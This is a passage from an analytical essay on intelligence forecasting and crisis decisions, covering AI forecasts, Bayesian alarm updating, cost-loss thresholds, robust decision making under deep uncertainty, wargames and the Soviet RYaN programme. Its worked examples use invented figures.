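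RAND could build a track record faster by publishing many forecasts in advance and updating them. A 20% risk over eight months is about 2.8% a month. If nothing changed in Iran, the probability for the rest of the year should have fallen to about 8% by the start of October. If the system still returned 20% then, its operators should have been able to explain what had become more dangerous. RAND could also test the new system on the 298 scored questions from its closed crowd forecasting programme, but many of the answers may have been in the language models' training data.

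A single probability is also hard to use. *Telling the Future* argues that decision-makers need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, by RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), similarly argues that forecasting should complement analysts' established methods rather than replace them. If the 20% estimate rested mainly on signs of a split in Iran's security forces, for example, an analyst could ask intelligence collectors to look for defections, and a minister would know which news should change his mind.

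## How likely must a crisis be before a government should act?

In May 2026, RAND's system estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would fall. Whether a government should act on an estimate like that depends on how much acting would cost and how much loss it would prevent. The border case shows a simple way to work this out, using invented numbers.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose the neighbour attacks in 0.4% of months, or about once in 21 years. The defence ministry has software that compares satellite images of the border and sounds an alarm when troops look ready to move. The alarm sounds in 90% of months when an attack follows, but also in 5% of months when none does, and it has sounded this month.

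In 10,000 such months there would be 40 attacks, and the alarm would sound before 36 of them. It would also sound in 498 of the 9,960 months without an attack. Of these 534 alarms, 36, or about 6.7%, would come before an attack. An attack would therefore be about 17 times as likely as usual after an alarm, but about 14 out of 15 alarms would be false. Only 4 of the 9,466 months without an alarm would end in an attack, about a tenth of the usual rate.

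Bayes' rule is the same calculation with probabilities in place of counts. If A is an attack and S is the alarm sounding, then

$$P(A\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(S\mid A)\,P(A)+P(S\mid \text{no }A)\,P(\text{no }A)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.004}{0.9\times 0.004+0.05\times 0.996}\approx 0.067$$

Odds are easier to update than probabilities when more evidence arrives. Before the alarm, the odds of an attack were 40 to 9,960, or 1 to 249. The alarm is 18 times as common before attacks as in quiet months (0.9 divided by 0.05), so the odds become 18 to 249, which is again a probability of 6.7%.

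Now a radio listening station with the same error rates also sounds an alarm. If its errors are independent of the satellite software's, the analyst can multiply the odds by 18 again, raising them to 324 to 249, a probability of about 57%.

But suppose the second alarm comes from another company's software, which uses the same satellite images. It will sound whenever the first one does, whether or not an attack is coming, so the probability stays at 6.7%. In most real cases, the second alarm is partly independent of the first. If it follows the first alarm in 95% of attack months and 50% of quiet ones, the analyst should multiply the odds by only 1.9, which gives a probability of about 12%. An agency that buys forecasts from several suppliers has to check for this overlap, because all of them may be using the same news reports.

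Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, propose treating linked sources as a single source and estimating its reliability. Each new report from that source changes the estimate, so the analyst must also reweigh its earlier reports. This greatly complicates the calculation, and they expect analysts to need software.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

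Reinforcing the border costs an amount C whether or not the neighbour attacks. If the neighbour attacks an unreinforced border, the country suffers a loss L that reinforcements would have averted. When the probability of an attack is p, the average cost of doing nothing is p times L. Reinforcing is therefore the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, or

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose C is €500 million and L is €6.5 billion, which makes the threshold 7.7%. With only the satellite alarm, the probability is 6.7% and the expected loss from doing nothing is about €440 million, less than the cost of reinforcing, so the government should hold off. A partly independent second alarm would raise the probability to 12% and justify sending the troops.

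This result is so close to the threshold that a small change in the assumed rate of attack would reverse it. If the neighbour attacked in 0.5% of months instead of 0.4%, the satellite alarm alone would raise the probability of an attack to 8.3%, and the government should reinforce. Those rates equal one attack every 17 years and one every 21 years, and no country has a long enough record of a single border to tell them apart. The rule also assumes that reinforcements work and do not themselves provoke an attack.

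The more robust lesson is that the threshold is low. A government that acted whenever the probability reached 7.7% would reinforce the border about 12 times without an attack for every time one came, and would still be right to do so. Cheaper precautions, such as cancelling leave, can be justified at even lower probabilities if they avert enough of the loss.

Governments can often wait for more evidence before deciding. If a listening station will report within two days and there will still be time to move troops afterwards, it makes sense to wait for the report. Once the time left is no longer than the troops need to get into position, waiting amounts to deciding not to act.

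### Pearl Harbor recalculated

Blum and Paté-Cornell built a model for this choice between warning now and waiting, and applied it to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. On 26 November, American naval intelligence believed that Japan's aircraft carriers were at Sasebo, a port in southern Japan. From the next day, nobody intercepted any radio signals from them. The Office of Naval Intelligence took the silence to mean the carriers were still in home waters.

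The model starts with the carriers' possible targets. Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated from documents of the time that an American analyst should have given Manila Bay in the Philippines a probability of about 86% and Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, a little under 10%. They then divided the Pacific into large triangles and assumed that the fleet would probably move closer to its target every half-day.

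The model updates its probabilities after every half-day of radio silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that silence was 80% likely if the carriers were at home or far out in the open ocean, but only 50% likely if they were close to a target. As the silence continued, an imminent attack on Manila became less likely and a long voyage more likely. The model then compares the cost of an alert with the expected loss from a surprise attack, assuming that the forces on Oahu needed two days' notice.

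The model recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, although the attack probability it calculated that day was too small to see on the paper's graph. The probability was still only about 0.5% for the following four days on 5 December, and 2.5% for the following week on 6 December. The model recommends an alert because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a successful attack, which makes the threshold 0.001%. With the border case's threshold of 7.7%, it would not have recommended an alert at all.

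Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that a warning should reflect the consequences of each scenario and not only which one is most likely. This conclusion is sound because it follows from the cost-loss rule, regardless of what happened in 1941. Their case that the Navy should have issued an alert on 2 December is much weaker. They found no document that compared the cost of an alert with the loss from an attack, so they based their figures on what they call "the authors' sense of history". They admit that the alert decision depends strongly on these figures, especially on the size of the loss. People who know that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor will probably find it easy to rate that attack as ten times worse than anything else Japan might have done.

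The choice of dates also favours the model, because Blum and Paté-Cornell ran it only on the days before the attack. With a threshold of one in 100,000, it might have recommended alerts in many other tense weeks that ended without an attack. Running it on all of 1941 would have shown how many false alarms the Navy would have had to accept.

Hindsight shaped only part of the model. It starts with the carriers at Sasebo, where the Navy believed they were, although the fleet was leaving the Kuril Islands for Hawaii at about that time. It also rates Manila the most likely target throughout. Blum and Paté-Cornell point out that the model can't show an analyst that her starting probabilities are wrong, and that it can only issue alerts for attacks somebody has already imagined. Hawaii was not on the Army's list of places Japan might try to occupy, but Blum and Paté-Cornell added it as a target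 because other reports had warned that Japan might act "unpredictably".

### How the probability reaches the minister

American analysts have to express likelihood in set phrases, which ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) tie to ranges of probability.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
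| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the border case, 6.7%, 7.7% and 12% are all "very unlikely", so a minister would read the same phrase whether he should hold off or send the troops. At the National Academies workshop, Barbara Mellers doubted that a seven-point scale makes enough distinctions. It clearly doesn't for decisions about rare disasters, because their thresholds mostly fall within the lowest two ranges.

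Percentages would solve this, and the idea is old. Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that in the 1970s the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency wondered why his analysts couldn't state likelihoods in percentages, as weather forecasters did. The agency tried it in 1976 but soon stopped. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also recommended explicit percentages and wanted the agencies to include forecasting in their guidelines for analysts.

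The 2026 proposal by Stebbins and colleagues at RAND is more modest. Analysts would use well-defined forecasting questions and numerical probabilities within the existing standards, alongside scenario planning and red teaming, in which colleagues argue the adversary's side. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes how to break a broad policy problem into questions that forecasters can answer. For the border, an analyst might first sketch how a war could start and then ask for the probability of each step, such as the neighbour calling up its reserves before 1 December. The proposal fits how agencies work, so it is more likely to be adopted. But as long as the final report has to use the seven phrases, the minister may never see the more precise numbers.

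The standards also require analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. A report must not give both in the same sentence. According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, this rule has not ended confusion between the two, partly because agencies define confidence differently and partly because the same facts affect both measures. In the paper's example, analysts judge that one country "almost certainly will invade" another but have low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because they cannot be almost certain if the evidence is that poor. The paper's options for reducing the confusion range from better guidance to replacing confidence levels.

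A confidence rating would still be useful to a minister if it showed how much the probability might change. If he has to decide today, a probability of 6.7% justifies the same decision whether it is based on decades of records or on a guess. But if he can wait a week, he has more reason to order extra satellite passes when the figure is a guess, because the results could easily move it above the threshold.

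AI adds more uncertainty. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 analysts and other officials for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. They then gave 16 senior officials a fictional crisis over election security, with invented results from an AI system. The officials were much more sceptical of these results than they would be of other intelligence. They were willing to use them as a reason to investigate, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action. One said they knew so little about AI that "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". This is the opposite of automation bias, but the officials may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching them. Hughes and colleagues expected the demand for extra assurance to fall as officials got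 used to AI.

The officials' wish for corroboration makes sense under Bayes' rule, since a second, independent alarm raises the probability of a crisis on the border from 6.7% to 57%. But they would have to check that the second source is independent, and corroboration is useless if it arrives after the last date for moving troops.

Hughes and colleagues recommend reports that anyone can understand, with technical details available on request and short expert briefings just before important decisions. They also suggest that analysts combine a model's accuracy and its past consistency into one confidence rating, to help them choose the right phrase for likelihood. A single rating is convenient for busy ministers but could easily mislead them. The satellite software gives the right answer in 95% of months. A minister who hears that it is 95% accurate may think there is a 95% chance of attack,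 when the correct figure is 6.7%. Analysts need the two error rates and the base rate to work that out, and a single rating can't replace them.

### Why governments ignore sound warnings

Officials may understand a warning and still do nothing. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the great intelligence failures came more from leaders dismissing correct estimates than from analysts missing the evidence. He thought no reorganisation could prevent this, because the usual remedies either take up too much of leaders' time or create new problems. For example, an agency that always reports the worst case will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

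Betts's notes include a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues predicted war to him every year, and he reputedly said that he had been wrong only twice in telling them there would be none.

*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals always precede a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. The border example explains much of this paradox. After an attack, investigators would find in 36 cases out of 40 that the satellite alarm had sounded, and ministers who had ignored it would look negligent. The investigators would have no reason to look at the 498 quiet months in which it had also sounded. A government that correctly waited for both alarms before acting would still miss 19% of attacks. Those failures are inevitable, but dismissing a 57% risk is an avoidable mistake.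 An inquiry can tell the two apart only by working out how probable an attack was at the time.

Leaders also wait for certainty. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a meeting at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define an unmistakable sign of war, and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Before the war of October 1973, Israel relied on having 48 hours of clear warning, enough time to mobilise its reserves. Its intelligence service was waiting for Egypt to prepare air strikes on Israeli airfields, but Egypt had decided not to attempt them.

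Egypt had also held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s so that Israeli analysts would get used to seeing troops there. In effect, the exercises raised the false-positive rate of Israel's warnings. If the neighbour in the border case held enough exercises to set off the satellite alarm in 20% of quiet months instead of 5%, an alarm would mean only a 1.8% chance of attack, and the software would be nearly useless even though it worked as well as before.

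Strong prior beliefs can have the same effect. In early 2022 the French and German governments did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious about invading Ukraine, while the Americans and British did. If one government starts from a 1% chance of war and another from 20%, an alarm as informative as the satellite one should raise their estimates to 15% and 82% respectively. Both would have used the evidence correctly, so sharing more of it may not bring them to agree in time.

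Copple wants military planners to act on ambiguous warning rather than wait for certainty. The cost-loss rule supports this, since a threshold of 7.7% is far below certainty. Waiting also uses up the lead time. Wirtz writes in *The key to intelligence success* that by the time matters are "cut and dried" it is generally too late to act effectively.

For civil wars, the obstacles often involve money and responsibility. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues and published by New York University, lists unclear mandates, missing triggers for action, and too few people and supplies where violence is about to break out. Donors dealing with current emergencies also have little time for places that are only at risk. Monnier and colleagues cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper estimating that each dollar spent on prevention saves 26 to 75 dollars in countries that have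 not yet had a conflict.

If that is roughly right, governments should spend far more on prevention than they do. One likely reason they don't is that the government paying for the precaution bears only part of the loss. Suppose the border in the example belongs to a distant country, and a foreign donor would pay the full 5 for the precaution but suffer only a tenth of the loss of 65. The donor's threshold is then 5/6.5, or 77%. The donor might ask for better data, but better forecasts would not change its share of the loss.

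Monnier and colleagues recommend clear thresholds for action, agreed procedures between agencies and flexible funding over several years. Setting a threshold in advance should help, because officials can argue about costs and losses while they still have time. However, Monnier and colleagues give no evidence that agencies with such thresholds respond sooner. A threshold is of little use when people cannot agree on how likely a crisis is.

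### What repeated false alarms cost

Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was among those who expected one in May, but none came. According to Betts, Elazar later complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues.

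There is better evidence from tornadoes, which are far more common than wars. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports research which found that a higher share of false alarms significantly increases deaths and injuries. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of the warnings in 2011 were false. After a devastating tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, that year, the National Weather Service found that many residents had stopped taking the sirens seriously because they seemed to go off so often. On the border, 93% of the satellite alarms are false. Unlike residents who hear a siren, ministers can question the analyst who warns them, so false alarms may affect them less, but nobody seems to have measured this.

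The cost-loss rule can include this damage. Suppose every needless reinforcement costs an extra amount k because people trust the next warning less. The government should then act when

$$p>\frac{C+k}{L+k}$$

If k is 2, the threshold rises from 7.7% to 10.4%. This justifies being a little more cautious about warning than the simple rule suggests. It does not justify waiting until an attack is likely, unless false alarms do enormous damage. For the threshold to reach 50%, k would have to be 55, which is 11 times the cost of the reinforcements.

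Agencies can also try to reduce k. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, advises forecasters to state the uncertainty in every warning and to explain afterwards why a false alarm happened. Before the first alarm, an analyst could tell the minister that about 14 in 15 alarms will be false, but that the reinforcements are still worth paying for once a second source agrees. The minister would have less reason to stop listening to her after the third quiet month.

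## How can a government decide when no probability can be trusted?

The defence ministry could apply the cost-loss rule to the border because it knew roughly how often the neighbour attacked and how often its own alarms were wrong. In the other version of the story, the neighbour's ruler has died and rival generals share command. The ministry has no such figures for this situation because the old records describe a different kind of government. One analyst puts the chance of an attack this month at 10%, another at 50%, and neither can prove the other wrong.

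### From Knight to deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. An insurer can measure the risk of fire because it has records of thousands of similar houses, but nobody has that many records of armies split between rival generals.

Later decision theorists replied that a person can always assign each outcome a probability that reflects her own beliefs, and weight the outcome by it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, accept that this is the only logically consistent way to decide when the theory's assumptions hold. But experts regularly underestimate how often they will be surprised. And when several parties have to agree on a policy with little evidence, each can choose probabilities that support the policy it already wants, so the calculation does not resolve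 their disagreement.

All three worked at RAND, where analysts had long argued about the value of large computer models of war. Lempert told Scientia (2018) that when the British fleet sailed for the Falklands in 1982, sceptics asked the modellers how the battle would unfold, pointing out that they knew both sides' forces in detail and had a month to run their models. The modellers declined, saying their models were only for "insight". Bankes later gave that answer a clearer meaning with exploratory modelling, in which analysts run a model many times to learn what would happen if each set of guesses were right.

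Knight's distinction was about probabilities. Deep uncertainty, as Lempert and colleagues define it, also covers disagreement about how the world works and about what matters. An analyst who expects a civil war and one who suspects a bluff would build different models. Ministers may also disagree about how much a province is worth, and better data on the generals would not resolve that.

### Three options for the border

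The ministers can hold back, order a reversible state of readiness (for example, by cancelling leave and moving fuel forward), or deploy the whole army. The table gives invented losses in units of €100 million.

| Option | Loss if the neighbour is bluffing | Loss if it attacks | Regret if bluffing | Regret if it attacks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
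| Reversible readiness | 5 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Full deployment | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Regret is the gap between the loss from an option and the smallest loss that any option would have brought in the same future. If L(a, f) is the loss from option a in future f, then

$$R(a,f)=L(a,f)-\min_{b}L(b,f)$$

If the neighbour attacks, full deployment is best, with a loss of 20. Holding back leads to a loss of 100, so its regret is 80. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician L. J. Savage proposed around 1950, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that option is readiness, and choosing it requires no probability estimate.

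A wide range of probabilities can lead to the same choice. If the chance of an attack is p, the expected losses are 100p for holding back, 5 + 35p for readiness and 30 − 10p for full deployment. Readiness has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 8% and 56%. Both analysts' estimates lie in that range, so the ministers can order readiness without deciding who is right. A more exact forecast would not change their choice.

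A minister who orders readiness is still acting as if the probability were between 8% and 56%, but people can agree on such a range far more easily than on a single number. Lempert and colleagues allow probabilities late in an analysis, to find out how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. If the first analyst had said 3%, which is below that range, the two analysts would still disagree about what to do, and the ministers would need a better option or more information.

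Other cautious rules favour full deployment. A minister who wants the smallest worst loss should choose it, because its worst loss is 30, compared with 40 for readiness. Ben-Haim (2015), in *Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making*, recommends fixing the goals a government must achieve and choosing the option that achieves them over the widest range of surprise. Suppose the goal is to keep the loss below 50. Readiness would miss it if losses were 25% higher than estimated, while full deployment would miss it only if they were 67% higher. Ministers therefore have to decide what they most fear before anyone can tell them which option is robust.

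Another fault of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose a general adds a fourth option, striking first, which would bring a loss of 90 if the neighbour were bluffing but only 5 if it were about to attack. Every minister rejects it. But the smallest loss in an attack is now 5 instead of 20, so the largest regret of readiness rises from 20 to 35. The largest regret of full deployment is still 30, so the rule now selects full deployment, even though the losses from both options are unchanged.

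The simplest remedy is to remove unacceptable options before working out the regrets. Someone has to watch for these options, because an official who wanted full deployment could propose a first strike just to tilt the result. According to Lempert and colleagues, Savage himself warned that people could manipulate the rule by lying about how seriously they took each future, and he saw that it can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters. Lempert and colleagues respond by using regret mainly to find where a plan fails and leaving the final choice to discussion. That makes manipulation easier to notice, but the discussion can still end in disagreement.

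### Running a plan through thousands of futures

Real plans must allow for more than two possible futures. Robust decision making, the method that Lempert and colleagues developed, uses computers to explore hundreds to millions of them. Analysts then look for a robust option, which does acceptably well in most of those futures even if it is not the best in any.

The work starts with four lists: what the government could do, what it cannot control, how it will judge success, and how these things affect one another. For the border, the things it cannot control might include how fast the neighbour's troops can move, whether the generals cooperate and how many reservists report for duty. Analysts turn the lists into a simulation. If they disagree about how the generals will behave, they can build several versions.

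The computer then runs every option through a large set of futures, each with a different combination of values. Next, the analysts look for the conditions that the failures have in common, which are much more useful to a planner than an average score. In a water-planning example from RAND's review of its work on uncertainty (2012), three-quarters of the futures in which the basic plan did badly fell into two groups. In one, the population grew fast and people saved little water. In the other, it grew slowly and people saved water anyway, so the plan wasted money.

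The last step is to revise the plan and test it again. If readiness at the border failed mainly when few reservists reported, the ministry might add an earlier call-up for engineers and drivers. Robust plans are often adaptive, meaning they specify in advance how the government will change course as it learns more. The process ends when the ministers can see which failures remain and are willing to accept them.

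*Multi-Objective Robust Decision-Making Approach to a Joint Problem Under Deep Uncertainty* (Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah, 2026) applies these ideas to a hypothetical case based on Australia's submarine programme. The Royal Australian Navy has six diesel submarines and plans to replace them with eight nuclear-powered ones by the mid-2050s. It can recruit sailors and officers only at the lowest rank, so a shortage of experienced officers takes years to repair. Recruiting too many people leaves some idle on full pay. The researchers simulated the fleet from 2020 to 2062. The deeply uncertain factors were 16 rates at which people leave the Navy and the delivery dates of the eight new submarines.

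The team first used software to search for good plans, assuming that all the best estimates were right. It found 28, each with a different balance between cost and available submarines. The team then ran every plan through 20,000 futures and counted it as robust if an average of at least five submarines were available in 80% of them, and only six plans passed. In a second search, the software tested each candidate plan on 25 varied futures instead of one. It found 29 plans, none of which fell below five submarines in any of the 20,000 futures. The second search took 225 hours of processor time, compared with 24 for the first.

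The first 28 plans failed mostly in futures where junior officers left at high rates. Knowing this, a navy can watch those rates and raise pay or recruitment before it runs short of crews.

The size of the gap between the two sets of plans is less convincing, because it depends on which futures the researchers chose. The best estimate of each of the 16 leaving rates was in the lower half of the range they tested. For second-rank officers, it was 1.5% a quarter, the bottom of a range that went up to 3%. Most of the 20,000 futures were therefore worse than the best estimate, and plans tuned to that estimate were bound to do badly. Plans tuned to the middle of each range might have done much better.

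Turan and colleagues also found that late deliveries had almost no effect on the number of available submarines. But they let each submarine arrive at most six months early or late, so they did not test a delay of five years, which could plausibly happen with a new kind of submarine. The 80% standard also implicitly relies on probability, since counting futures in this way treats them all as equally likely.

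Lempert and colleagues answer this kind of objection by including as many different futures as possible, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one. People who disagree with the analysts can add their own. This is a good reason to publish the ranges and let critics change them. But an extreme future can still make an expensive plan look necessary, and somebody has to decide whether to take that future seriously.

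RAND has also tried the method on weapons stocks. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) simulated many thousands of possible twenty-year series of military campaigns to find a robust mix of air-launched munitions. The best mix depended partly on the rules for restocking after each campaign, so a planner who compared only the initial stocks could have chosen badly. Because both studies measured success within their own simulations, they show that the method can expose weak plans, but not that governments that use it fare better in real crises.

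### Assumptions, signposts and hedges

Assumption-based planning needs no computer. RAND developed it for the US Army, which sponsored the original report, *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 1993). Planners list every assumption behind an existing plan. They then pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning a plausible event could make them false.

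Suppose the border plan depends on the assumption that the neighbour needs three weeks to bring up fuel. The planners choose a signpost, an observable sign that the assumption is weakening, such as new fuel tanks near the front. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold. For example, the government might persuade a third country not to sell the generals fuel trucks. Hedging actions prepare for the assumption's failure, and might include storing ammunition near the border. Unlike an indicator, which changes the estimated probability of an attack, a signpost shows that the government's plan is going out of date, which can happen even while an attack remains unlikely.

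Before the war of October 1973, Israel relied on getting 48 hours of clear warning, which was a load-bearing assumption of this kind. Writing the assumption down might have led somebody to ask what the army could do with only ten hours' warning, though it would not have revealed when Egypt would attack.

The method can also show that a plan has not been thought through. When Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) applied it to Force XXI, the US Army's plan for the next century, they had to add a step to try to connect the plan's assumptions about the future with the actions it recommended. The method's weakness is that planners can protect only the assumptions they notice.

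Governments therefore also need general reserves. RAND lists past shocks such as the fall of the shah of Iran and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and argues that each shock on such a list is unlikely but at least one will very probably happen. If a ministry listed 20 unrelated shocks, each with a 3% chance in any year, the chance of at least one would be 46% within a year and 95% within five. Detailed plans for all 20 would be expensive, and 19 might never be used. Spare transport aircraft and trained reservists would help with many of the shocks.

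### Scenarios and wargames

Scenario exercises rely on people's imagination rather than on simulation, and suit the foresight that Kerbel recommends. Participants usually write three or four different stories about the future and test their plans against each. The best-known success comes from the oil company Shell. Zalman (2019) reports in *Maximizing the Power of Strategic Foresight* that Shell had considered a serious disruption of supply before the 1973 oil embargo, and recovered faster than its competitors. One success is weak evidence, because people rarely retell the cases where a company prepared for something that never happened.

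RAND's "Day-After" exercises connect the story more closely to a decision. Officials first face a looming crisis, then the aftermath of a disaster, and finally return to the present to decide what to do. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, was similarly useful because it showed that hospitals could not cope with a rush of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Those findings mattered however unlikely a smallpox attack was, because other epidemics would strain the same hospitals.

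A story can mislead people who treat it as a forecast. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) criticise "futurethink", the use of fictional scenarios to predict how AI and other new technologies will affect security. Vivid detail makes a story feel more likely, although every added detail makes it less so. For example, an attack that follows a shooting at a checkpoint cannot be more probable than an attack for any reason. People also tend to anchor on one scenario, so an exercise meant to broaden their thinking can narrow it.

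In Montgomery and Nelson's main historical example, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Studying an unlikely disaster can be reasonable if the loss would be large enough. But they argue that these scenarios did harm by encouraging a policy of keeping nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, which made sense against a surprise attack but increased the risk of an accidental war. They also criticise the "one percent doctrine" that the US government applied to Iraq's weapons programmes, under which officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. Under the cost-loss rule, a 1% chance can justify a cheap precaution, but can justify a war only if the threatened loss is enormous.

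Their own remedy is partly sound. They want scenario writers to consult experts, include existing threats and avoid "heroic assumptions" about technology, while being creative enough to produce new ideas. But a rule against assuming major breakthroughs would exclude some of the surprises that most need attention. Applied strictly in 2020, it would probably have ruled out a scenario in which AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters by 2026. Writers can include such a breakthrough as long as nobody treats that as evidence that it is likely. Zalman sees the opposite danger, that hurried exercises merely confirm what participants already believe. Her example is the popular idea that future wars will take place in megacities, which extends a known trend and leaves out wars elsewhere.

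A wargame adds opponents who respond to each other's moves. If officers playing the rival generals cut the border region's power supply before moving any troops, the ministry learns of a danger its plan may have missed. But each game follows only one path through the crisis, and the players may choose differently from the real generals. A ministry may also manage only a few wargames a year, whereas the submarine researchers could run 20,000 futures. So if the attackers win three games out of four, this does not mean that a real attack would succeed 75% of the time.

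One way to combine games with models is to have software play the opponent. RAND describes a combat simulation in which the enemy either used its forces as well as the model allowed or followed its known doctrine. Planners get a range of outcomes without having to guess exactly what the enemy will do, but the results still depend on how well the model evaluates moves.

Analysts can also combine forecasts with games, much as in the RAND proposal by Stebbins and colleagues. After the border game, for example, they could ask forecasters or a forecasting agent every week for the probability of a large power cut in the region before 1 December. They would then be tracking whether a danger that nobody had thought to ask about before the game was growing. The ministry should not ask the players for this forecast, because acting out an event can make it seem more likely.

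### When there are only days to decide

Most of these methods are slow. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) allows 8 to 12 months for even a qualitative analysis of an investment problem. The generals at the border could have attacked long before then. Computing is rarely the main delay. Ten processors running in parallel could finish the longer submarine search in about a day. Collecting data, building a model and getting the parties to accept it take much longer.

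A ministry can do much of this before a crisis. For a study of rapid long-range strikes with conventional weapons, RAND reduced a large set of futures to three kinds of test: reacting in time, finding moving targets and destroying deeply buried ones. Officials can quickly check a new proposal against a few such tests. Small models also help. RAND describes one that treats the spread of terrorism like that of a disease, and estimates that an analyst could use it to learn within an hour which combinations of assumptions matter most. But somebody has to build such a model beforehand, and it will help little if the crisis depends on something it leaves out.

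Ministers can draw up a table like the one for the border in an afternoon, and it shows them which facts to check first. Readiness suits both analysts only if it would keep the loss from an attack to about 40. If the figure were 50, the analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 50% should prefer full deployment, while the one who puts it at 10% should still prefer readiness. With two days left, the ministry would do better to find out how well half-prepared troops could hold the border than to keep arguing about the probability.

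## Can a forecast bring about the crisis it predicts?

The three-option table made the drawbacks of readiness look small, partly because it left out how the neighbour might react. An army that cancels leave and moves fuel forward looks much the same from across the border whether it means to defend itself or to attack. If the neighbour's generals respond by preparing their own forces, a false alarm may lead to war.

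Forecasts can change events in other ways. A government that expects unrest may crack down and turn a protest into a revolt. An adversary who knows which signs a model relies on can hide or fake them. A warning can also prompt a government to prevent an attack, and the forecast is then recorded as a false alarm.

### When a precaution looks like an attack

Suppose the satellite alarm has sounded and the government reinforces the border, although the probability of an attack is only 6.7%. A week later, the listening station reports that the neighbour's troops are getting ready to move. The neighbour may be reacting to the reinforcements. Suppose it would react this way in 80% of cases where it planned no attack and 90% of cases where it did. The report then raises the probability only to about 7.5%. An analyst who did not know about the reinforcements would treat the report as a second, independent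 alarm and put the probability at 57%.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House from outside the agencies, found a gap in American work on the Soviet Union. Many officials told the Board that they could not match secret American military activity with the Soviet activity that might have been a response to it (*The Soviet "War Scare"*, 1990).

The cost-loss rule can account for provocation through its existing term k, the harm done by each needless reinforcement. Suppose reinforcing the border has a 20% chance of provoking a war that would not otherwise have happened, and that this war would cost €4 billion. In units of €100 million, k is then 0.2 × 40 = 8, and the threshold for acting rises from 7.7% to 17.8%. A government can reduce the chance of provoking a war by choosing precautions that are of little use for attacking, such as digging bunkers,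 or by inviting foreign observers.

### What RYaN calculated

The Soviet Union's RYaN programme, named after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, is the best-known example of a warning system that may have made war more likely. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, thought the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack if it gained overwhelming superiority. In the 1970s the KGB built a computer model to show when the United States was close to gaining it.

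According to the Advisory Board, the model combined tens of thousands of weighted facts about military, political and economic strength. Its developers reportedly chose the kinds of factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 people updated the data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received monthly results.

The model set American power at 100. Its experts believed that a Soviet score of 60 would make the country safe from a first strike, though they would have preferred 70. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly blacked-out passage in the Board's review, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had ever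 made plans based on the model, and could not tell how much it influenced the members' thinking.

The figure of 45 may have been a fair estimate of relative strength, since the Soviet economy was falling behind, but it was not a forecast of an attack. The KGB had assumed that American superiority might lead the United States to attack. No nuclear power had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another, so the KGB had no past cases for testing that assumption or the thresholds of 40 and 60. The Board suspected that the numbers impressed Soviet leaders anyway, because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

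### What the agents sent

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, added a worldwide search for signs of a coming attack. Unredacted (2014), a blog about declassified documents, reports that the KGB received money for 300 new posts. The staff drawing up the list of signs asked for more time but didn't get it, and some field officers thought the list was badly designed.

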